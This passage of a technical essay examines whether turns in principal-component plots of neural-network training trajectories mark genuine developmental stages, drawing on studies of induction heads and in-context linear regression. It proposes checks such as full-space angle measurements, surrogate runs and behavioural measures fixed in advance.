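In the form at step 7,000, many of the highest values occur where the next token begins with a space and so starts a new word, while many of the lowest occur where the next token continues the current word. Moving towards this form would therefore make the network end words sooner, and Hoogland and colleagues describe it as a heuristic for keeping words short. The model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many words are split into several tokens, and the model often has to predict whether a word is finished.

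This pattern seems to come from PC1 more than from anything that happened at step 7,000. The form's coordinates along the three components are 99, −5 and 14, so PC1 accounts for 98% of its squared length. Any point with a high PC1 score and small scores on the other two components would give much the same result. Hoogland and colleagues also note that the form is similar to PC1.

PC1 also has no turning point near step 7,000. Its score fell from 109 when the trajectory passed the form to −31 by step 17,700, as the network moved away from the tendency to end words early. If the network had just exhausted a heuristic about short words when the trajectory passed the form, we would expect the PC1 score to peak at about that time.

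The form at step 17,700 is more convincing. Its coordinates are −21, 33 and 30, so it mixes components. Its extreme values often occur at what Hoogland and colleagues call induction patterns, where a pair of tokens appears for the second time in a text. In one example, the model has to continue the word "Europa" 56 tokens after its previous appearance. Induction patterns are more common among values more than 1.5 standard deviations above average than in the texts as a whole.

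Induction heads handle exactly these patterns, and the form comes just after the stage in which the heads developed, so its timing and content both fit that event. The measurements also distinguish the form from PC2, so it isn't just another description of that axis. The evidence would be stronger if other mixtures of the same three components didn't show the pattern. The low values are harder to explain because the first five examples all involve a repeated placeholder for characters that software couldn't read.

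Hoogland and colleagues did not interpret the regression model's forms. An obvious candidate for the form at step 2,500 is predicting zero for every input, which the model learns to do early in training. This is the best strategy for a model that ignores the examples in its context. The model's average squared prediction reached a minimum of about 0.1 slightly after step 1,000. Hoogland and colleagues could have checked whether the form resembled a list of zeros, but they give no coordinates for it.

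### What the journal version kept

The 2025 journal version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, omits the forms. It divides training into stages using the LLC alone, and all eight boundaries are at the same steps as in the February 2024 preprint, so the stage division did not depend on the forms.

The main text doesn't explain why trajectory PCA was removed, but it cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's work on random walks as a warning about using dimensionality reduction to study loss landscapes. Liam Carroll, Hoogland and two other members of the group used the method again in the 2025 study of in-context linear regression, but this time they didn't look for cusps, vertices or forms.

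### Known solutions as landmarks

Carroll and colleagues studied a task for which they could write down two good solutions before training. Each problem is a hidden list of eight numbers, t. The network receives examples in which the output y is the inner product of t with an input x, plus noise, and has to predict the output for the next input. The number of different problems in the training data, M, ranges from 1 to 32,768 across runs, and one additional run has an unlimited supply.

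One solution is ridge regression, which fits the examples while favouring small values of t:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

In this formula, X holds the inputs seen so far, y is the column of their outputs, and σ² = 0.125 is the noise variance. This is the best method when the supply of problems is unlimited.

The other solution specialises in the M training problems t₁, …, t_M. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

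t̂ = Σ wₘtₘ / Σ wₘ, where wₘ = exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − tₘᵀxⱼ)²/2σ²).

For a finite set of training problems, this has the lowest possible expected error on those problems.

Suppose each problem is a single number t, and the training data contains only t = 1 and t = −1. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.8, the specialised solution estimates t as almost exactly 1, while ridge regression estimates 0.71. After ten examples with x = 1 and y = 1, ridge regression estimates 0.99, so the two nearly agree. But if the true value of t is 0.5, the specialised solution still estimates 1 after ten noise-free examples with x = 1, while ridge regression estimates 0.49.

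Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers, one for each value of M, all with 2.65 million weights and the same starting values. One problem appeared in every training set, and the researchers recorded all 16 predictions on each of 512 sequences from that problem, giving an 8,192-dimensional output space. They then ran PCA on the 2,203 checkpoints from every run together to get a single set of axes.

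Ridge regression and each specialised solution appear in the PC plot as fixed landmarks, placed by calculating the predictions each would make on the same sequences and projecting them onto the same axes. The axes were computed without these predictions, so they weren't fitted to separate the solutions or to put them near the trajectories.

| Problems in training data | Lowest error on new problems at step | Path in the joint PC plot |
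|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | straight to the specialised solution |
| 46 | 3,300 | towards ridge regression, then the specialised solution |
| 64 | 9,200 | towards ridge regression, then the specialised solution |
| 128 | 14,700 | towards ridge regression, then the specialised solution |
| 256 | 29,700 | ends between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | to ridge regression, and stays there |
| Unlimited | 150,000 (end of run) | to ridge regression, and stays there |

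As M increases, the path bends further towards ridge regression, the general solution, on its way to the specialised one. From 362 problems upwards, the network stays near ridge regression until the end of training. PC2 is the axis that best separates the two solutions, so a turning point in PC2 here means that the network stops approaching ridge regression and starts to specialise.

The date in the middle column isn't enough by itself, because every run has a step at which its error on new problems is lowest, including runs that never change course. The date can also jump, as it does from 3,300 to 9,200 steps when M rises from 46 to 64. This might happen if the error curve has two low points and a small change in the training data determines which is lower.

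### Checking the landmarks in the full space

A network plotted close to a landmark may not have learned that solution, because the first two components explain only 27.5% of the variance across the 24 runs. In root-mean-square terms, checkpoints are therefore about 1.6 times as far from the plane of the plot as their plotted points are from its centre. Two checkpoints can overlap in the plot and still make quite different predictions.

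Carroll and colleagues also measured the distance from each network to both solutions in all 8,192 dimensions, a measure that does not depend on the choice of projection. These distances confirmed which networks were close to ridge regression when their error on new problems was lowest, and which ended near the specialised solution.

This is stronger evidence than the forms provide. A form's centre comes from the curve, and researchers then look for a meaning that fits it. Ridge regression comes from a formula, so the experiment could have failed if the trajectories had turned far from it. The runs differ only in their training problems, and the size of the bend changes with the number of problems. A smoothing artefact or an accident of one run would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

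As the number of problems, M, grows, the specialised solution approaches ridge regression and the difference between their expected errors shrinks. Ending near ridge regression is therefore weaker evidence about whether a network specialised if it was trained on 32,768 problems than if it was trained on 512.

### What depends on PCA

Carroll and colleagues accept that the overall shapes in their plots are distorted Lissajous curves, but argue that the differences between runs are informative. This is reasonable, because a shape that PCA imposes on every run can't by itself explain why some runs bend towards ridge regression and others don't.

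Using 16 sequences instead of 512 to make the plot gave fairly similar curves. Using only the logarithmically spaced checkpoints changed little, but using only the evenly spaced ones gave noticeably different curves, because other kinds of variation then dominated. The appearance of the joint plot therefore depends on giving early training extra weight, although the distances in the full output space don't.

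The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence contribute most to PC2, which also fits its interpretation as a contrast between the two solutions. At that stage the network has seen only a few examples of an eight-number problem, so knowing the training problems makes a large difference. Later in the sequence, both solutions have enough examples to give similar answers. PC2 would have been hard to interpret this way if it had depended mainly on the last few predictions.

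However, the change of stage was known before the joint plot. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had already found that the error on new problems could fall and then rise, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. PCA also showed where the networks were heading, and it identified the relevant axis without using either formula. It's still unclear whether anyone would have recognised the turn as a stage boundary without the error curve and the landmarks.

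*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether geometric measures of training add anything to conventional ones in image classifiers. Gogulapati trained 15 networks, using five random seeds for each of three kinds of label: correct, randomly shuffled once, or reshuffled in every pass through the data. Measures of the shape formed by the networks' weights in the first five passes identified the kind of label with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Conventional measures, such as the loss and the size of the weights, reached 66.7%, and combining the two sets gave 60.0%. The study didn't test bends in PC plots, and Gogulapati treats its PCA as exploratory. But it shows that a geometric summary can reflect a real difference in training without improving on simpler measurements.

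### When the LLC and the trajectory disagree

The LLC may explain the detour, since the free-energy formula favours simple solutions at first and more accurate ones as the data grows. Carroll and colleagues found that, among fully trained networks that had specialised, the LLC rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the detours began. This is consistent with a network first learning the simpler method and later switching to the more accurate one.

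The same formula predicts that every network will specialise if trained on enough data, but those trained on 362 or more problems didn't. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the networks were too small, were trained too briefly or became less able to change, but don't reach a firm conclusion.

They also tracked the LLC during training. For some of the smaller values of M that produced a detour, the LLC rose sharply at about the time the network turned away from ridge regression. For larger values, the rise was weak or absent, even though the error on new problems and the PC plot both showed the change. A general fall in the LLC at that time may have hidden the rise. Locating boundaries by LLC plateaus can therefore miss a real change in behaviour, so a form with no boundary nearby, such as the one at step 168,900, isn't necessarily a false alarm.

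## Telling a change in behaviour from an artefact

To infer a stage boundary from a bend in a PC plot, we need four premises:

1. The recorded outputs represent the model's behaviour.
2. The trajectory turned in the full output space, and not only in the plot.
3. The turn is sharper or better timed than PCA and smoothing would produce anyway.
4. A turn like this marks a change of stage.

A bend can fail any one of these tests and still pass others, so passing one doesn't make up for skipping another.

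### Outputs that move while behaviour stays the same

Adding the same constant to all of a language model's logits moves the recorded outputs without changing any prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The constant multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) both give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

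Training does not directly change this constant. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Its entries sum to zero, so it has no component that shifts all the logits by the same amount. The constant can still drift as a side effect of other changes in the weights, but recording log probabilities instead of logits would remove this drift.

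The choice between logits and probabilities can also create or remove a bend. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The logit of the right answer exceeds that of the wrong one by t on the first question and by t − 10 on the second. As t rises from −5 to 15, the point (t, t − 10) moves along a straight line. The probabilities of the right answers start near (0, 0), reach (0.99, 0.01) at t = 5 and end near (1, 1), so their path has almost a right-angle corner. The model learned the first answer before the second, but a plot of the logit gaps would have no bend.

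Other changes are hard to see in probabilities. If the probability of a correct token rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, it moves by only 0.001, but the loss on that token falls by 6.9 nats, so it helps to look at both probabilities and their logarithms. A stricter check is the disagreement rate that Zhou and colleagues used for image classifiers, the share of test inputs that two checkpoints label differently. It isn't affected by changes in the outputs that leave the chosen labels the same.

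The untrained outputs in the 2024 regression analysis are a more serious problem. If all the recorded outputs varied equally, the untrained ones would account for 90% of the variance, and PCA would mostly describe them. Most of them come from rows of the final weight matrix that receive no gradient, so they are fixed random functions of the network's internal state.

This could explain the feature at step 106,100. Hoogland and colleagues found that most weights in the last normalisation layer collapsed towards zero between about steps 80,000 and 126,000. That would shrink many of the untrained outputs too, even if the predictions barely changed. The feature's range of influence, from 90,000 to 125,000, falls within this period. The bend may therefore reflect a real internal change that had little effect on behaviour. Repeating the PCA with only the 8 trained outputs would be a simple test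 of this.

### Measuring the turn in the full space

Suppose the plotted point moves at speed 1 and then reverses, while the outputs keep moving at speed 3 in a direction that the plot leaves out. The velocity changes from (1, 3) to (−1, 3). The angle θ between these satisfies

cos θ = (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8,

so the trajectory turned by about 37°, although the plot shows a turn of 180°. If the undrawn speed were 10, the true turn would be only 11°.

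We can measure the true turn by comparing the displacement over the h steps before time t with the displacement over the h steps after it:

d₁ = a(t) − a(t − h), d₂ = a(t + h) − a(t), cos θ = d₁·d₂ / (|d₁||d₂|).

No projection is involved, and the similarity matrix G already contains everything needed for the calculation.

A large angle isn't enough by itself, because some kinds of motion give large angles all the time.

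| Motion | Angle between successive displacements | Effect of a larger h |
|---|---|---|
| Steady motion in a straight line | 0° | none |
| Steady motion plus independent jitter | anywhere from 0° to 120° | angle shrinks |
| Random walk in many dimensions | about 90° | none |
| Independent jitter around a fixed point | about 120° | none |

The 120° angle arises because successive displacements share a checkpoint. If the jitter at three checkpoints is n₁, n₂ and n₃, the displacements are n₂ − n₁ and n₃ − n₂. When the jitters are nearly perpendicular and have length s, the inner product of the two displacements is about −s² and each has squared length of about 2s², so the cosine of the angle between them is about −1/2. A network that has stopped learning could therefore appear to turn sharply at every checkpoint.

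Evidence for a boundary must come from comparing displacements at different times. They should point in similar directions within each stage and in different directions on opposite sides of the boundary. This pattern should persist for several values of the interval h, as long as h is shorter than the stages.

Random projections offer another way to estimate the angle. If the path turns by θ degrees between d₁ and d₂, the score along a random axis in the full output space has a θ/180 probability of reversing. A turn of 37° would reverse about 21% of random scores, whereas a true reversal of 180° would reverse all of them. With 1,000 random axes, the estimate for a 37° turn would usually be within 5° of the true angle. This method requires storing only 1,000 scores for each checkpoint instead of millions of outputs. PCA can't force the scores to turn, because the axes don't depend on the run.

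Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, measured angles between successive displacements in weight space. They trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved a checkpoint after each one. The angles became obtuse soon after training began and turned acute right after each tenfold cut in the learning rate, at epochs 30 and 60.

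A one-weight example shows why the learning rate strongly affects the angle between successive steps. If the loss is λw²/2 and the learning rate is η, each step of gradient descent is 1 − ηλ times the previous one. With ηλ = 1.5, every step reverses the last. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, ηλ = 0.15 and all the steps go the same way, so the angle drops from 180° to 0°. Singh and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the weights oscillate mainly along the direction where the loss curves most steeply. The example only sketches what happens in a real network, since their checkpoints were thousands of steps apart, but the pattern held when they used checkpoints two to five times further apart.

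### Comparing the turn with surrogate runs

A random walk in the output space can in principle pass the first two tests, because every recorded output could be a genuine prediction and the full trajectory turns by about 90° at every step. Its PCA projection still has turning points at times when nothing special happened. To rule out this explanation, we need surrogates, artificial runs that share some properties of the real one but have no stage boundaries.

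To make a simple surrogate trajectory, we keep the length of each displacement between checkpoints, give it a random direction, and add up the new displacements. The surrogate has the same checkpoint spacing and changes of pace as the real run. We then apply the same PCA, smoothing and search for features. If 49 of 999 surrogates have a feature at least as sharp and as close to the proposed boundary as the real one, the estimated probability of such a match is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 5%. The search must be identical for the real run and the surrogates. If a researcher looked through three plots of the real run for any sort of cusp or vertex, the same three plots of each surrogate must be searched for any sort of cusp or vertex too.

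Singh and colleagues used a random walk in a similar way, and their formula shows why its steps should follow the learning rate. They compared the directions of every pair of checkpoints and found three blocks of similar checkpoints, separated exactly at the two learning-rate cuts. For a random walk in many dimensions, measured from its starting point, the cosine similarity between times s and t is

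√(Hₛ/Hₜ),

where s is earlier than t and H is the sum of the squared learning rates so far. With ResNet-50's schedule, the similarity is 0.71 between epochs 15 and 30 but 0.995 between epochs 30 and 90. A random walk would therefore also have a block of very similar checkpoints after the first cut. Singh and colleagues found that the network's checkpoints were more alike in direction than a random walk's, so its motion wasn't just a random walk. But the block boundary at epoch 30 isn't good evidence of a new stage of learning.

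Random directions also make an easy opponent, since a run can differ from a random walk without having any stages. A matched-spectrum surrogate keeps more of the way real outputs move together:

1. Divide each displacement by a smooth estimate of the speed at that time, so that fast early training doesn't dominate.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each output's displacements, which splits them into waves of different frequencies.
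3. Shift the phase of each wave by a random angle, using the same angle for every output at that frequency.
4. Reverse the transform, restore the original speeds and add up the displacements.

Apart from the changes of speed, these surrogates preserve any steady drift and how strongly each pair of outputs moves together at every frequency, but they scramble the timing of events. If the surrogates often have an equally sharp turn near the proposed boundary, ordinary correlations in the outputs are enough to explain the observed turn.

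### Turns without a change of stage

Even a real turn that no surrogate matches may not mark a stage boundary. Suppose a model has two outputs that both approach 1:

a = 1 − e^(−3t), b = 1 − e^(−t).

With only two outputs, the PC plot shows the entire trajectory, and there is no noise to smooth. The curve has a vertex at t = 0.95, when the model has learned 94% of the first output and 61% of the second. Each output follows the same equation from start to finish, so the vertex does not mark a change in how the model learns. The curve bends because the first output approaches its target faster than the second.

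If the rates were 100 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the model would almost finish learning the first output before it made much progress on the second. Most people would then call the bend a stage boundary, even though the equations stay the same throughout training. The two cases differ only in degree, so a researcher needs to say in advance how separate two periods of learning must be to count as stages.

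One useful distinction is between a change in what the network has left to learn and a change in how it responds to training. In gradient flow, as Zhou and colleagues explain, the outputs u on the training inputs move according to

u′ = −H∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The matrix H, called the neural tangent kernel, describes how adjusting the weights to improve one output affects the others. In the example with rates 3 and 1, H is constant and only the remaining errors change. Comparing H before and after a bend would show whether the response changed too. In one of Zhou and colleagues' image classifiers, ResNet-20, H changed rapidly until about step 100 to 500 and more slowly afterwards. The weights changed direction at about the same time.

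The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also affect how much a path bends. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) compares four optimisers on a small network, stopping each run once it reached 72% validation accuracy. Across 30 seeds, average tortuosity, a measure of how much a path winds, was 2.66 for the common optimiser Adam and 2.08 for plain stochastic gradient descent. Average test accuracy differed by at most one percentage point across all four. A winding path is therefore not a reliable sign of how much a network learned, though the networks could still have gone through different stages on the way to similar accuracy.

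Direction and behaviour sometimes change together. Singh and colleagues examined a case of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. For about 1,500 epochs, the direction of the weights barely changed and test accuracy stayed close to chance. Both had changed noticeably by about epoch 4,000. This is the kind of agreement we hope to see, although it comes from one setup and concerns weights instead of outputs.

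### Changes that leave no bend

A sudden change in behaviour can also occur without a cusp or an isolated vertex. If all the outputs advance suddenly along a straight line, the network might go from mostly wrong to mostly right in a hundred steps while only the pace of the trajectory changes. A graph of the distance between successive checkpoints would show the jump clearly, whereas the PC plot would show a straight line with a wide gap between points.

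A new skill can also involve too few inputs to affect the plot. Suppose a researcher records 10,000 outputs, 20 of which depend on a rare skill. Those 20 jump by 5 units halfway through training, while each of the others rises steadily by 5 units over the whole run. The jump accounts for only about 0.6% of the total variance, far less than the 5% and 7% that the third components explained in the 2024 models.

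Angles in the full space can detect this if the time window is short. If the jump takes 1% of the run, the skill moves the outputs by 22 units in that time, while everything else moves them by 5. The trajectory turns by 77° and then back. Averaged over 20% of the run, the turn is only 13°, which would be easy to miss. Measuring the rare inputs separately would be better still.

The 2024 regression model may also have changed without leaving a clear bend. Hoogland and colleagues tracked how much its predictions improved over the first four examples in a sequence and over the next four. At about step 23,000, the improvement over the next four levelled off while the improvement over the first four kept growing, but they found no form near that step.

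### Finding stages without a plot

Some methods divide training into stages without drawing a curve. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a network is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical measurements and chances of moving to other states. At each checkpoint, they calculated 14 measurements from the weights, such as their average size and variance, and they fitted the model to runs with 40 random seeds per task. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit but penalises extra parameters.

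On a modular addition task, the runs took different routes through the states, and some reached good test performance thousands of epochs before others. The network memorised its training data while still in the initial state. When Hu and colleagues changed the setup to make training more stable, the network learned about 30 times faster and every run followed the same route. Memorising and generalising still fell in different states. This is good evidence that the method can find real stages, because other researchers had already identified these two changes.

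But the method also divides smooth runs. All 40 runs of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures, went through the same sequence of states, even though Hu and colleagues describe the training as smooth. This could happen if a measurement rose steadily, say over 1,000 checkpoints. Splitting the rise into four equal pieces would leave each piece covering a quarter of the range, which would improve the log-likelihood by nearly 1,400. The criterion's penalty is only about 3.5 for each extra parameter, so four states would score far better than one, although the rise has no stages.

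Hu and colleagues also tested whether the states were related to how quickly a run learned. The share of checkpoints spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in learning time for modular addition, but only 9% for the image classifier. The modular addition result is partly guaranteed, because a slow run must spend more time in the states that come before success. The comparison is still useful because states that are unrelated to anything else about a run may just be convenient divisions of a smooth change.

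A hidden Markov model based on weights can't share the projection errors of a PC plot based on outputs. If both methods place a change at the same point in training across many runs, that is fairly strong evidence that something in the network changed. It isn't necessarily a change in behaviour, because the hidden Markov model's measurements come from the weights.

### A testing procedure

The most important step is to write down, before looking at the curve, which behaviour is expected to change, how to measure it and how close in time the bend must be. For example, Hoogland and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. Choosing the measure after seeing the curve makes a chance match likely. If each of ten independent measures has a 10% chance of changing near any given step, there is a 65% chance that at least one will change near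 a meaningless bend.

| Test | Error it catches | Result that counts against the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the bend with a behavioural measure chosen in advance | picking whichever measure happens to match | the measure changes outside the agreed time range, or not at all |
| Replace logits with probabilities and their logarithms, and drop untrained outputs | movement that doesn't affect predictions | the bend disappears |
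| Measure angles in the full output space | a sharp turn created by projection | the angle is no larger than at other times |
| Use a second list of inputs that played no part in finding the bend | a quirk of the original inputs | the bend is missing or at a different step |
| Train again with new seeds | an accident of one run | the behaviour changes again but the bend doesn't reappear near it |
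| End the training window earlier or later | a turning point that PCA must place somewhere | the turning point moves with the end of the window |
| Halve and double the checkpoint spacing and smoothing width | corners from sparse checkpoints and circles from smoothing | the sharpness depends mainly on the setting |
| Run the same search on both kinds of surrogate | features that the method finds in runs without stages | more than about 5% of surrogates match the real feature |
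| Change the timing of the learning-rate schedule | a turn caused by the optimiser | the bend follows the schedule while the behaviour changes at its usual time |

A bend can fail some of these checks and still be real. Smoothing can hide a real bend if it is wider than the stage, so a researcher should first check that the method can find a known change of similar length. A bend may also be missing from a second list of inputs because the skill is rare, so both lists need enough examples of it. A change that is visible in probabilities but not logits can also be real, as the two-question example shows.

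New seeds are more useful when behaviour changes at different steps in different runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained their regression model with five seeds and found that the LLC boundaries came in the same order at slightly different steps. If the bend moved with the boundary from run to run, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Ordinary seeds may not move the boundary far enough to show this, so changing the training data instead can help. Carroll and colleagues varied the number of regression problems, which moved the turn by thousands of steps.

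Even then, the bend and the behaviour could move together because both depend on how fast the network is learning overall. A stricter test would delay one skill without changing the rest of training, perhaps by withholding the examples needed to learn it. If the bend marks the start of that skill, it should be delayed too, and if it still comes at its usual time, something else caused it.
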